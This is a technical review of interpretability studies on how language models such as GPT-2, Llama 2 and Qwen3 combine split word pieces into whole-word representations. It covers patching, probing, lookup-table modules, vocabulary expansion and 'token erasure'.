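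In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, copying everything at the last token after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. That copy includes any information that heads in layers 0 and 1 have moved there from the earlier token. If the larger models have heads like those in the smallest one, those heads attend to the right token, but the information they move has little effect on which word the model ends up with. A head's attention to a word piece in layer 0 is not evidence that the model composes the word there.

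The low figure could also arise if GPT-2 forms the word early and then keeps attending to the first token, because the failed run would supply the wrong token each time. But when Busigin and Pinter put MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones, they did the most damage between about layers 5 and 12 in the models with learned positions. This suggests much of the composition itself happens late.

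Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization continues beyond the first layer and that attention is only part of it. They also suggest that one layer may have been enough to capture the main mechanism in a 12-layer model. The larger GPT-2 models give little support for this, although Busigin and Pinter didn't test the smallest one.

Busigin and Pinter place each word directly after an opening marker at the very start of the input, which may make GPT-2 look slower than it is in ordinary text. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's embedding for the first position has an exceptionally high variance, which gives that position an unusually high attention score. Further into a text, the preference for nearby tokens grows strong enough to outweigh it. In a three-token input, the opening marker may therefore draw attention away from the word piece. Patching the same words in the middle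 of a paragraph would show whether this matters.

### Early layers favour nearby tokens

Models rarely read artificially split words at the start of an input. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test on ordinary text from the Pile, without singling out split words. They recorded the residual stream at a token in a long passage, then cut the passage down to its last few tokens and recorded it again. If early layers process only the immediate surroundings, the two vectors should be nearly the same in those layers and differ in later ones.

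All of a model's vectors share a large common part, which would make any two of them look alike. The team therefore subtracted the average vector before taking the cosine similarity:

$$\cos\left(h_{\text{full}} - \bar{h},\; h_{\text{short}} - \bar{h}\right)$$

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones, falling gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then levelling off. But it was below 1 even at layer 0, and ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1. Early layers therefore depend more on nearby tokens, but they also use the rest of the text.

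Neighbouring tokens already make a difference by the end of layer 0, because the similarity was much lower even there when the team cut the passage down to the current token alone. This suggests that the vectors did not stay similar simply because each layer changes the current token's embedding only a little.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, the vectors at word fragments and less common words had barely changed. Those at common words such as "the" and "of" had changed more, and those at punctuation marks the most. The team guesses that a fragment has to become part of a word before the model can do much else with it, while a comma or a common word can start collecting information from further away at once. (Some full stops and line breaks also act as "resting positions" for attention, with very long vectors, and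 cutting the text may change which ones do so.)

This fits the idea that the model processes word pieces using nearby tokens first. But the group of fragments also includes whole words that have their own token, so the test doesn't isolate detokenization. The gradual change up to layer 10 shows when the model brings in wider context, and it could finish assembling a word well before that.

### Deleting and swapping layers

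If a few early layers put words together, removing one of them should do more harm than removing a layer from the middle. Lad and colleagues tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from the Pile. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring ones, then compared the model's predictions with those of the unmodified model.

Interfering with the first layer ruined the models' predictions, which became extremely uncertain across all tokens rather than fixed on one. Deleting or swapping middle layers did remarkably little harm, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one.

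Lad and colleagues interpret the first layer as an extension of the embedding, although this result seems at first to support early detokenization. Because of Pythia's parallel design, the MLP in layer 0 processes only the current token. Deleting the layer removes both this processing and the first use of context, and every later layer then receives vectors unlike those it received in training. The deletion would therefore also harm performance on text made up entirely of single-token words.

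*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes another deletion experiment, whose result is harder to reconcile with the detokenization account. Only the very first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse. If layer 1, the second layer, has a special role in assembling words, one might expect deleting it to hurt predictions noticeably more than deleting later layers.

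An average over all tokens could easily hide the damage, however. Suppose one prediction in ten depends on a word the model has just assembled, and that deleting a layer raises the average loss on those predictions by 0.5. The loss over the whole text then rises by only 0.05, and perplexity, the usual measure of prediction error, increases by a factor of

$$e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$$

Neighbouring layers may also perform part of a removed layer's function. In Llama 2, removing the MLP output of layer 0 harmed split words about as much as removing that of layer 1. Beyond layer 3, removing any one MLP output left canonicity almost unchanged, at above 0.93. Early layers do have a larger effect than later ones when researchers measure the word itself. A deletion experiment that reported the loss separately for tokens that follow split words could connect the two kinds of result.

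### How long earlier tokens go on mattering

A model keeps attending to earlier tokens after it has assembled its words. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) interfered with the vectors at every position except the current one and looked for the layer after which this no longer harmed the answer. They used four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2.

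One intervention replaced the earlier vectors with random ones of the same length. Another froze them, so that all later layers read the same vectors. On questions about capital cities, freezing did little harm to the models' performance from about halfway through their 32 layers, and random vectors did little harm in roughly the last 30% of layers.

The researchers also replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. When they did this before a certain layer, the model answered "Paris". In the top third of the layers, the replacement had no effect, and the model still answered "Rome".

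The layer after which earlier tokens stop mattering depends heavily on the task. A model trained for mathematics could still do simple sums when random vectors replaced those of earlier tokens, but only if the replacement was limited to the last 10% of its layers. On one reading comprehension test, Mistral 7B matched its normal performance with earlier tokens' vectors frozen only when the freezing began after layer 30 of 32.

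Earlier tokens remain important long after word assembly. Llama 2 has nearly finished assembling a six-token word by layer 6, but its accuracy on the capitals task stayed close to chance when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens at layer 8 or before. A complete word is apparently not enough to answer the question. The model may still have to add facts to the country's name, and freezing also stops it from processing the rest of the question. So the importance of earlier tokens in the middle layers doesn't show that detokenization is still going on.

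### A lookup table for token sequences

If early layers recognize familiar sequences, a model that can look those sequences up instead should have more layers left for other work. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with a module called Engram.

At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses them to find entries in a very large table. It joins these entries into one vector *e*, which depends on nothing but those tokens. A gate then compares *e* with the current residual stream *h* and decides how much of it to add:

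$$\alpha = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here *d* is the length of *h*. If the entry doesn't suit the context, the gate can close. (The module also mixes in the outputs at a few earlier positions, which makes little difference to performance.)

Cheng and colleagues compared two 30-layer models that each have 27 billion parameters, were trained on the same text and use the same amount of computation per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token. In one, the researchers replaced some of these MLPs with Engram tables.

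The researchers used the logit lens to read both models' intermediate predictions. The Engram model's were closer to its final predictions than the other model's were to its own, especially in the early layers. The researchers also compared the two models' vectors at the last token of named entities. The Engram model's vectors at layer 5 were most similar to the other model's at about layer 12, which they interpret as a sign that the lookup makes the model effectively deeper.

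In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table tried at each layer in turn worked best in the second. In the first layer, the gate has no context to use, and in later layers the model has already done part of the work itself.

The second layer is layer 1 counting from zero, the same layer in which Llama 2's attention first brings in the previous token. The match is suggestive, but it depends partly on what the gate needs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, has Engram in the same two layers as the 27-billion-parameter model, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), but this adds little evidence. According to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), these are layers 1 and 14 counting from zero, and the developers chose them to balance memory use during training.

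The comparison is hard to interpret, mainly because the tables hold much more than the identity of words. When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram's output off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never run without the tables in training, which may exaggerate the losses. An entry for the end of a name can supply facts about whoever or whatever has that name, and this alone would make an early layer resemble a later one. The comparison shows that looking up short sequences early is useful, but not that the early layers of the Engram model have stopped assembling words.

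Patching could test that. If the table combines the tokens into a word, swapping the early attention outputs between *po|or* and *err|or* should change the word much less in the Engram model than in the model without it. For longer words, attention would still have to help. The words *an|t|ic|ipa|tion* and *par|t|ic|ipa|tion* share their last four tokens, the longest sequence that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks up. At *tion*, the table therefore returns the same entries for both words, and the model has to get the difference between *an* and *par* some other way.

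## Reading the whole word from its last token, and when this fails

Once a model has assembled a word, an experimenter should be able to read the word from the vector at its last token. In Llama 2 7B, Kaplan and colleagues did this for most words. Whether the model recognizes a word can depend on how the word is split into tokens, and the splits that fail give some idea of why.

### Telling words from nonwords

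Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the vector shows that the tokens form a word. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from a collection of Project Gutenberg books and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among them. Tokens kept their usual positions, so *ing* from *direct|ing* stayed at the end. Otherwise a classifier could have spotted nonwords just from tokens in unlikely positions.

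The classifier labelled each vector according to its four nearest neighbours among vectors with known labels. In the first layers of Llama 2 7B, it did little better than chance. Words and nonwords separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% in layer 13, then dropped slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed similar trends.

To check whether the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together, Kaplan's group repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, but the word isn't finished yet. Accuracy reached only 61%, which they take as evidence that the classifier responds to whole words.

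The control doesn't quite settle the question, because the last position also has more evidence that the sequence is familiar. In a three-token word, it can draw on two pairs of neighbouring pieces, while the second-to-last position can draw on only one. The classifier's mistakes fit this explanation, since it labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and accepted "nonwith" as a word. Related words may also have helped. If "directed" was among the labelled examples, "directing" would have been close to a real word, whereas a shuffled nonword would have had no related word among them.

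### Recovering the word itself

Kaplan and colleagues used the logit lens and Patchscopes to find out which word a vector represents. For the logit lens, they took single-token words of more than three letters from Wikipedia articles and split each at random into two to five tokens. In a second version, they added a typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. They counted a word as recovered if the vector at the last token was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other token's.

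For the naturally multi-token words, which have no embedding to compare with, they used Patchscopes.

| Words in Llama 2 7B | Method | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split words | logit lens | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled words | logit lens | about 40% | 66% |
| Naturally multi-token words | Patchscopes | 64% | 77.4% |

Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so lucky guesses contribute almost nothing, even over 32 layers. Recovery rates were only slightly lower without the 100 tokens of context before each word, from which a model could sometimes guess the word.

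Misspelled words are a harder test because the model has to correct the word as well as assemble it. Some typos are also ambiguous. "Hose" could be "house" or "horse" with a letter missing, or it could be spelled correctly.

The logit lens recovered the most words around layer 15, and Patchscopes around layers 5 to 7. The tests used different words, but the logit lens also requires the vector to resemble an embedding, while Patchscopes only requires that the model can turn it back into text.

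### What a failed readout shows

Patchscopes failed to recover 22.6% of the naturally multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may lack these words. That is possible, but Patchscopes can also fail to recover a word that the vector does represent. It inserts the vector at the input of a second run, where the model normally receives embeddings. A vector from layer 20 may hold the word in a form that only later layers can use, so the lower success rate after layer 7 doesn't mean that the model has lost the word.

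The prompt can cause failures too. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used a similar readout on four sizes of Qwen3.5. Larger models generally yielded more usable words and pieces, but the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. Mehta and colleagues suspect that it tended to start writing out its reasoning instead of repeating the word. If so, the failure came from how the model responds to prompts, not from whether it had assembled the word.

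A model that repeats a word correctly may not have combined its tokens into one representation. To repeat "unhappiness", it only has to write *un*, *h* and *appiness* in order, which it could do even if the vector stored the three tokens separately. A question about the word's meaning would be a better test. The logit lens doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the vector with the embedding of the whole word.

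### Why some splits fail

Busigin and Pinter compared good and bad splits of the same word in Llama 2 7B. They scored each split by canonicity, which is how similar its late-layer vector is to the whole word's, and looked at which tokens the model predicted next.

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity | Top prediction after the whole word | Top prediction after the failed split |
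|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | *sh*, *own* | 0.96 | *show*, *n* | 0.29 | *in* | *ights* |
| median | *med*, *ian* | 0.92 | *media*, *n* | 0.26 | *household* | *ation* |
| gender | *g*, *ender* | 0.98 | *ge*, *nder* | 0.36 | a comma | *8* |
| cried | *c*, *ried* | 0.92 | *cr*, *ied* | 0.29 | *out* | *ie* |

After both "shown" and *sh|own*, the three most likely next tokens are *in*, *on* and *below*. After *show|n*, they are *ights*, *roll* and *eth*. The first would turn *n* into "nights", just as *ation* after *media|n* would make "nation". After *advance|d*, the model predicts *raft* and *iet*, which would make "draft" and "diet". In these cases, the model continues the last piece as if it started a new word.

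Oddly, some of the failed splits are the ones a person would choose. The splits *show|n* and *advance|d* follow the structure of the words, whereas *sh|own* produces an "own" that is unrelated to the word's meaning.

The length of the last piece may matter more. In all four words in the table, and in "advanced", the successful split has the longer last piece. *Vanced* is nearly enough to identify the word by itself, while *d* could belong to thousands of words, so attention has to supply almost all the information about the word. But length can't be the whole explanation, because *po|or* succeeds and *err|or* fails, though both end in the same token. Busigin and Pinter also chose the words in the table from those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits, so the pattern would need checking on all of their words.

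The model may have learned to misread *show|n* because of the tokenizer. "Shown" has its own token, so wherever *show* and *n* were adjacent in the training text, they must have continued as something else, perhaps two words run together. It is therefore reasonable for the model to predict the rest of another word. The model should never have seen *sh|own* stand for "shown" either, yet it handles that split well, perhaps because *own* often ends a word, while a lone *n* usually needs more letters after it.

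### Predicting success from an early layer

If the early layers determine whether the model assembles a word, their vectors should already show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe that consists of a single direction. They took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, then subtracted the average vector of the failed group from that of the successful group:

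$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The further a new word's vector points along $\hat{d}$, the more likely the word is to succeed. They measured the vectors after layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, by which point the model has largely assembled a two-token word. (An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking.)

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
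|---|---|---|
| isolated words | isolated words | 0.94 |
| words in Wikipedia sentences | words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.97 |
| isolated words | different words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.91 |

The last result shows that the probe doesn't depend on the words being isolated. At this depth, little information from the surrounding text has reached the word's last token, so its vector is much the same with or without a sentence before it. Across twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. When Busigin and Pinter shuffled the labels for Llama 2, the probe's performance fell to chance.

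These scores would be lower on a full sample, because the test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. Much of the probe's success could also come from the last token itself. If most splits that end in a single letter fail, a direction that separates single letters from longer pieces would predict failure without measuring whether the model has combined the tokens. Busigin and Pinter kept all splits of a word in the same part of the data, but words in different parts can still share a last token. Testing the probe only on pairs with the same last token, like *po|or* and *err|or*, would remove this shortcut.

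Even a probe that relied on the last token could be useful. Busigin and Pinter suggest using it to flag badly assembled words before a model finishes its answer, or to compare tokenizers without judging the model's output.

### Giving the assembled word back to the model

A readout shows that an experimenter can get the word out of the vector. Whether the model can use the vector as a word is a harder question, and Kaplan and colleagues tested it by adding naturally multi-token words to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B:

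1. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which the word was readable from its last token, and took the vector from that layer. They left out any word that they couldn't read at some layer.
2. They rotated the vector to match the model's input embeddings, using a rotation fitted on existing tokens. A second rotation produced the output vector that the model needs to predict the word.
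3. They trained two matrices to adjust the new vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged.

If $\hat{e}$ is a new input embedding after the rotation, the adjusted version is

$$e = \hat{e} + W_E\,\hat{e}$$

where $W_E$ starts at zero. A second matrix does the same for the output vectors. Kaplan's group call the method free of fine-tuning, and the model's original weights do stay the same. But each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, which makes about 34 million trained numbers in total. That is only about 0.5% of the model's size, but it means that the test doesn't use the assembled vectors exactly as the model produced them.

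For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the average of the pieces' embeddings in place of the assembled vector. This version had the same trained matrices, so the extra training can't by itself explain a difference between the two. They measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token:

| Text | Original model | Averaged embeddings | Assembled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
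| English Wikipedia | 0.522 | 0.473 | 0.519 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.211 | 0.532 |

With the assembled vectors, the model is almost as accurate as before and has 10.5–14.5% fewer tokens to process. The averages do worse everywhere and fail badly in Arabic. Averaging ignores token order, so two words made from the same tokens in different orders would get the same embedding. This probably hurts accuracy more in Arabic, where Llama 2's tokenizer tends to split words into many short pieces.

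These figures cover all tokens, including the many that the change didn't affect. On the new words alone, the model chose the new token only 17.1% of the time in English. It often still began to spell the word out, and counting the word's old first piece as correct too raises its score to 28.4%, compared with 32.2% for the original model. In Arabic it chose the new token 40.2% of the time, close to the original model's 41.3% for predicting the first piece. Predicting a whole word is harder than predicting its first piece, which makes the Arabic result more impressive.

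Together with the readouts, this is good evidence that the last token's vector can stand in for the word. The evidence covers only words that had already passed the Patchscopes test.

### Languages that need more pieces

Vocabulary expansion matters most for languages whose words a tokenizer splits into many pieces. Mehta and colleagues found that with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a text in Odia takes about ten times as many tokens as the same text in English, although both have a similar number of characters. Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English.

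They tried the method on 14 languages, mainly with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unlike Kaplan's group, they then trained the embeddings directly. For most languages with non-Latin scripts, assembled vectors were a better starting point than averages or other simple methods, in several cases by about 20 percentage points. For Latin-script languages, averaging the pieces worked best.

This seems to contradict the English results from Llama 2, where averages did worse. The extra training could explain the difference, since a rough starting point matters less when training can correct each embedding separately. The models and tests also differ. Success after this training shows that the assembled vector is a useful starting point, but not that the model can use it unchanged.

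The method did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker internal vectors, which we would expect if a model learns to assemble words only in languages with enough training text.

They also found that the model assembles parts of words before the whole word. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into *L*, *ay* and *la*. "Lay" was readable at *ay* after the first layer, and "Layla" at *la* after the fifth. This happened in several languages, usually with the beginnings of words. It supports the idea that the middle tokens of a long word pass on partly combined pieces, such as "antic" in *ant|ic|ipa|tion*. But a model could also repeat "Lay" from a vector that held *L* and *ay* separately, and a readout can't show that the last token uses the combined piece.

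Mehta and colleagues then developed FragMend, which adds such pieces to the vocabulary as well as whole words. With only 1,000 training texts, it found two to three times as many new entries. A piece can occur in many words, and each word gives it a slightly different vector, so they had to choose one. In a reading test in Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, taking the vector from the word where the piece was readable earliest scored four to five points higher than averaging over all the words. The choice made no difference in Amharic.

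### Whole prompts in unusual pieces

A few badly assembled words may do little harm if the rest of the text makes the meaning clear. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 English benchmarks with the prompts split into randomly chosen valid tokens or single characters, so that every word could be affected. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

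| Instruction-tuned model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Most of the models still perform well on text cut up this way, though they never saw it in training. Their performance drops further as the pieces get smaller, but smaller pieces can help when a task depends on spelling. Llama 3.1 counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases when the text was split into single characters, up from 66.5% with its usual tokens.

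Llama 3.1 can recover an oddly split word but can't reliably tell the odd split from a spelling mistake. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to repeat oddly split words and correct any typos, the instruction-tuned version got 92.0% right and the base version got 90.8%. They then showed each version two forms of a word, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split unusually, and asked which was misspelled. The instruction-tuned version got 55.8% right and the base version got 48.2%, both close to guessing.

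Base models given prompts split into single characters produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear", which partly fits the question but is full of errors. Zheng and colleagues think that these models continue the style of what looks like a badly spelled prompt, whereas instruction-tuned models have learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. In their experiments, models became resistant to odd splits when they were trained on instructions and responses separated by a template. A base model's garbled answer is therefore poor evidence that it failed to assemble the words.

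The English results don't carry over to every language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran six benchmarks in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. Random splits lowered average performance by 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting text into single characters lowered it by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Performance fell more in languages whose words normally need more tokens.

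Unusual splits also make prompts longer, but most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the normal ones, so where the cuts fall matters apart from prompt length. It is less clear why the losses are larger in some languages, because languages that need many tokens also tend to be rarer in training data, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

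Larger models do a little better. On a multilingual question-answering test, the loss fell from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 8B on English questions split in many different ways, and report that this makes it more robust. Their best version rose from 71.8% to 74.8% correct on randomly split questions, but it improved just as much on normally split ones, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The average relative loss barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. The training therefore made the model better at the task but not much less dependent on the usual splits.

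## Loss of token information at the last token

As a word becomes readable at its last token, its separate tokens become harder to read there. Feucht and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in 2024 and called it *token erasure*. They had expected the vector at *Wars* in "Star Wars" to store something about *Star*.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The probes stop detecting the tokens, but other evidence suggests that much of the information changes form and remains accessible to the model.

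### Probes for neighbouring tokens

For every layer, Feucht and colleagues trained five linear probes. Each takes the vector at one position and names a nearby token: the current one, the next one, or one of the three before it. The training text was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile. They then tested the probes on three kinds of material:

- **Subjects of factual statements.** CounterFact is a set of prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3.
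- **Multi-token words.** These came from 500 Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens in all.
- **Multi-token names.** A language-processing program, spaCy, picked these out of the same articles.

The result was the same for all three and in both models. At the last token of a word or name, accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues summarize this as the tokens becoming less recoverable around layer 10. At other tokens, accuracy fell gradually. It also fell gradually on 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile, while accuracy for the next token rose with depth, as one would expect, since the model is predicting that token.

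The loss also depends on a token's position within the name and is greatest at the last token. The study is inconsistent about the earlier tokens. Its appendix reports a milder drop at the first and middle tokens of a subject, while a figure caption places the effect only at the last token.

Single-token subjects don't show the drop. From their vectors, the probe could identify the previous token almost 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside the subjects, so being the subject of a sentence isn't enough to cause the drop. The comparison with multi-token subjects is somewhat uneven, though, because the token before a single-token subject comes from the prompt's template and is probably a common word that is easy to guess, whereas the token before *Wars* is part of the name. The drop from layer to layer is better evidence because it is measured on the same tokens.

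For the Wikipedia words, Feucht and colleagues divided the text at spaces. That leaves punctuation attached, so "together," would count as a two-token word whose last token is a comma. The similar results for names suggest that commas don't cause the whole effect.

### Whether uneven training explains the drop

A probe does badly on inputs that were rare in its training data. If pieces of names were rare in that data, that alone might lower the probe's accuracy on them.

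Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for Llama 2. If the probes were poor at recognizing pieces of names, they would also do badly at the first and middle tokens of a name, but the sharp drop doesn't appear there. Subject and non-subject test sequences also occurred at similar rates in the training sample, with a median count of zero for both. The effect remained when they removed the few non-subject sequences that were common in the sample.

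The first argument is stronger, but neither fully covers the case that a linear probe handles worst, in which the model stores the current token in one direction at ordinary positions and in another at the ends of words. Because each layer has a single probe fitted to all positions, that probe may learn mainly the direction used at ordinary positions. Training a separate probe on last tokens alone would show whether a second direction exists.

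The probes are also large for the amount of text they are trained on. Each Llama 2 probe has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, but the sample contains on average only 13 examples of each token. For Llama 3, which has 128,000 tokens, the average is about three. Rare tokens have even fewer examples, and names tend to consist of rare tokens. The shortage of examples could explain why accuracy is good in the first layers and bad by layer 9 only if tokens become harder for a probe to learn to read as the vectors grow more complicated. That is possible, and a larger training sample would test it.

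### The erasure score

If erasure marks the end of a word, one can turn the observation around and search for sequences that show it. Feucht and colleagues defined a score for any run of tokens from position *p* to position *q*. It is built on the drop in a probe's confidence between layer 1 and layer 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}_i(\text{token at } t+i) - P^{(9)}_i(\text{token at } t+i)$$

Here $P^{(\ell)}_i$ is the probability that the layer-$\ell$ probe gives to the correct token, looking from position *t* to position *t + i*. For a sequence of *n* tokens, the *erasure score* is

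$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}} + \delta(q,0)}{2n+1}$$

For each position in the sequence, the two sums include the drops for the two tokens before it. A token's drop goes into $D_{\text{in}}$ if the token belongs to the sequence and into $D_{\text{out}}$ if it comes before the sequence. The score rises with $D_{\text{in}}$ and falls with $D_{\text{out}}$. For example, Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into *Cal*, *g*, *ary*. If *Cal* becomes harder to read from the vector at *g*, the score of the full word rises, but the score of *g|ary* falls because *Cal* lies outside that sequence. The extra term $\delta(q,0)$ raises the score when the last token becomes hard to read from its own vector.

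With invented numbers for *pat|rolling*, the calculation looks like this:

| Vector at | Token to recover | Inside the sequence | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rolling* | *rolling* | yes | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| *rolling* | *pat* | yes | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| *rolling* | one before *pat* | no | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| *pat* | one before *pat* | no | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| *pat* | two before *pat* | no | 0.1 | −0.1 |

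$$\psi = \frac{0.8 + 0.9 - 0.3}{1 + 2\cdot 2} = \frac{1.4}{5} = 0.28$$

This clear case scores only 0.28, but the maximum for a two-token sequence is 2/5 = 0.4, reached when all information about both inside tokens is lost and nothing changes outside. The maximum rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, for three tokens and keeps rising with length, so the score favours longer sequences.

Some two-token sequences nevertheless score well above 0.4. "Storm", as two tokens, averages 0.716 in Llama 2 and is the second-highest entry from the Pile. Its contributions must then add up to 5 × 0.716 = 3.58. Erasure inside the word can supply at most 2, so at least 1.58 must come from the three outside terms, where a negative drop raises the score. This means the tokens before "storm" became much easier to recover between layers 1 and 9, perhaps because attention hadn't yet delivered them at layer 1. Nearly half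 of a high score can therefore come from something other than erasure.

### Reading out an implicit vocabulary

To divide a document into units, Feucht and colleagues score every possible run of tokens, including single tokens. They then go down the list from the highest score to the lowest, accepting each run that doesn't overlap with one already accepted. The accepted runs cover the whole text. The multi-token units that appear more than once across the documents are this method's estimate of the model's implicit vocabulary, and each unit's score is averaged over its appearances.

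In a Wikipedia passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the method recovers "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "silences" (0.20) from Llama 2. It also joins "low bass" (0.42) and leaves "percussive" and "dissonances" split into separate tokens.

Feucht and colleagues ran it on 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 documents from the Pile, then compared the output with the multi-token words and names in those texts:

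| Model and text | Recovered sequences that are known words or names | Multi-token words that the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 44.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2, Pile | 29.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3, Wikipedia | 5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3, Pile | 3% | 0.1% |

The match is weak, and the best figure may be slightly too high. It is the exact sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names, so a one-word name such as "Kuwait", which is on the Llama 2 list, may have been counted twice.

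The low recall is partly due to the procedure, since a word that occurs only once in the 500 articles can't qualify, however clearly the model treats it as a unit. But recall also depends heavily on the choice of layer 9 as the end point. With layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead, precision for words in Llama 2 stayed between 31% and 33%, while recall fell from 1.6% to 0.2% or 0.3%. The footprint isn't a robust way to list a vocabulary when it depends this much on the layer chosen.

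Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's units are simply larger. Its tokenizer already has single tokens for many words that Llama 2 has to assemble, so what is left to store would be phrases and chunks of code. The list of units includes "gold medalists" and "External links", the heading that closes many Wikipedia articles, but also "order of the NK" and "Elisio de Med", which break off in the middle of a word or name. In an article about a Paralympic swimmer, the top-scoring unit starts with a full stop, continues with "After the Games she commented", and ends with an opening quotation mark. It's hard to see what a model would gain by storing that as one item.

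Nobody has a list of the units that Llama 3 uses, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that without one they can't tell a true unit from an error of the method. An independent test would be to check whether Patchscopes decodes each recovered sequence as a unit from its last token, and whether sequences with low scores fail that check.

### Erasure as a trace of word-building

Feucht and colleagues call erasure a "footprint" of the process that forms words, and the timing is consistent with that. In the patching experiments on Llama 2, the last token's vector was enough to identify a two-token word after about layer 2 and a six-token word after about layer 6. Both layers fall between layers 1 and 9, where the erasure score measures drops in token information.

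But more than one process in those layers could hide the separate tokens from a probe at the last token. Neurons like those in OPT may subtract the token they detect. Attention to the earlier tokens also falls, so information about them isn't renewed. And if the model adds facts about a name to the same vector, those additions may obscure the token information already there. Busigin and Pinter cite erasure as complementary evidence for detokenization, but their own experiments don't measure it, so the causal and erasure results have not yet been linked.

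Word pairs such as *po|or* and *err|or* would be a good test of whether erasure accompanies word-building. If it does, a probe for the current token should lose *or* faster in *po|or*, which the model assembles, than in *err|or*, which it doesn't. Copying the layer 1 attention output from *po|or* into *err|or* should then also make *or* harder for the probe to detect in *err|or*.

Even that wouldn't show that the model *needs* to erase the token information. To test this, one could put the information back, for instance by adding the embedding of *or* to the vector at layer 5, and check whether the vector still represents "poor". If it does, the erasure is a by-product rather than something the model needs.

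Invented names would provide another, easier test. Feucht and colleagues examined only subjects that the model could state correct facts about, and they raise the question of what happens with plausible invented towns or people who aren't famous. If the vector at the last token of an invented name lost information about its tokens just as quickly, erasure could hardly be a sign of a stored vocabulary item.

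### Whether the tokens are lost

A linear probe can fail to recover information that a vector fully contains. Suppose the vector has two entries, and the model represents token A as (1, 1) in some words and (−1, −1) in others, and token B as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the entries always identifies the token, because it is 1 for A and −1 for B. But a linear probe uses a weighted sum of the entries, so it cannot classify all four vectors correctly, because no straight line separates A's vectors from B's.

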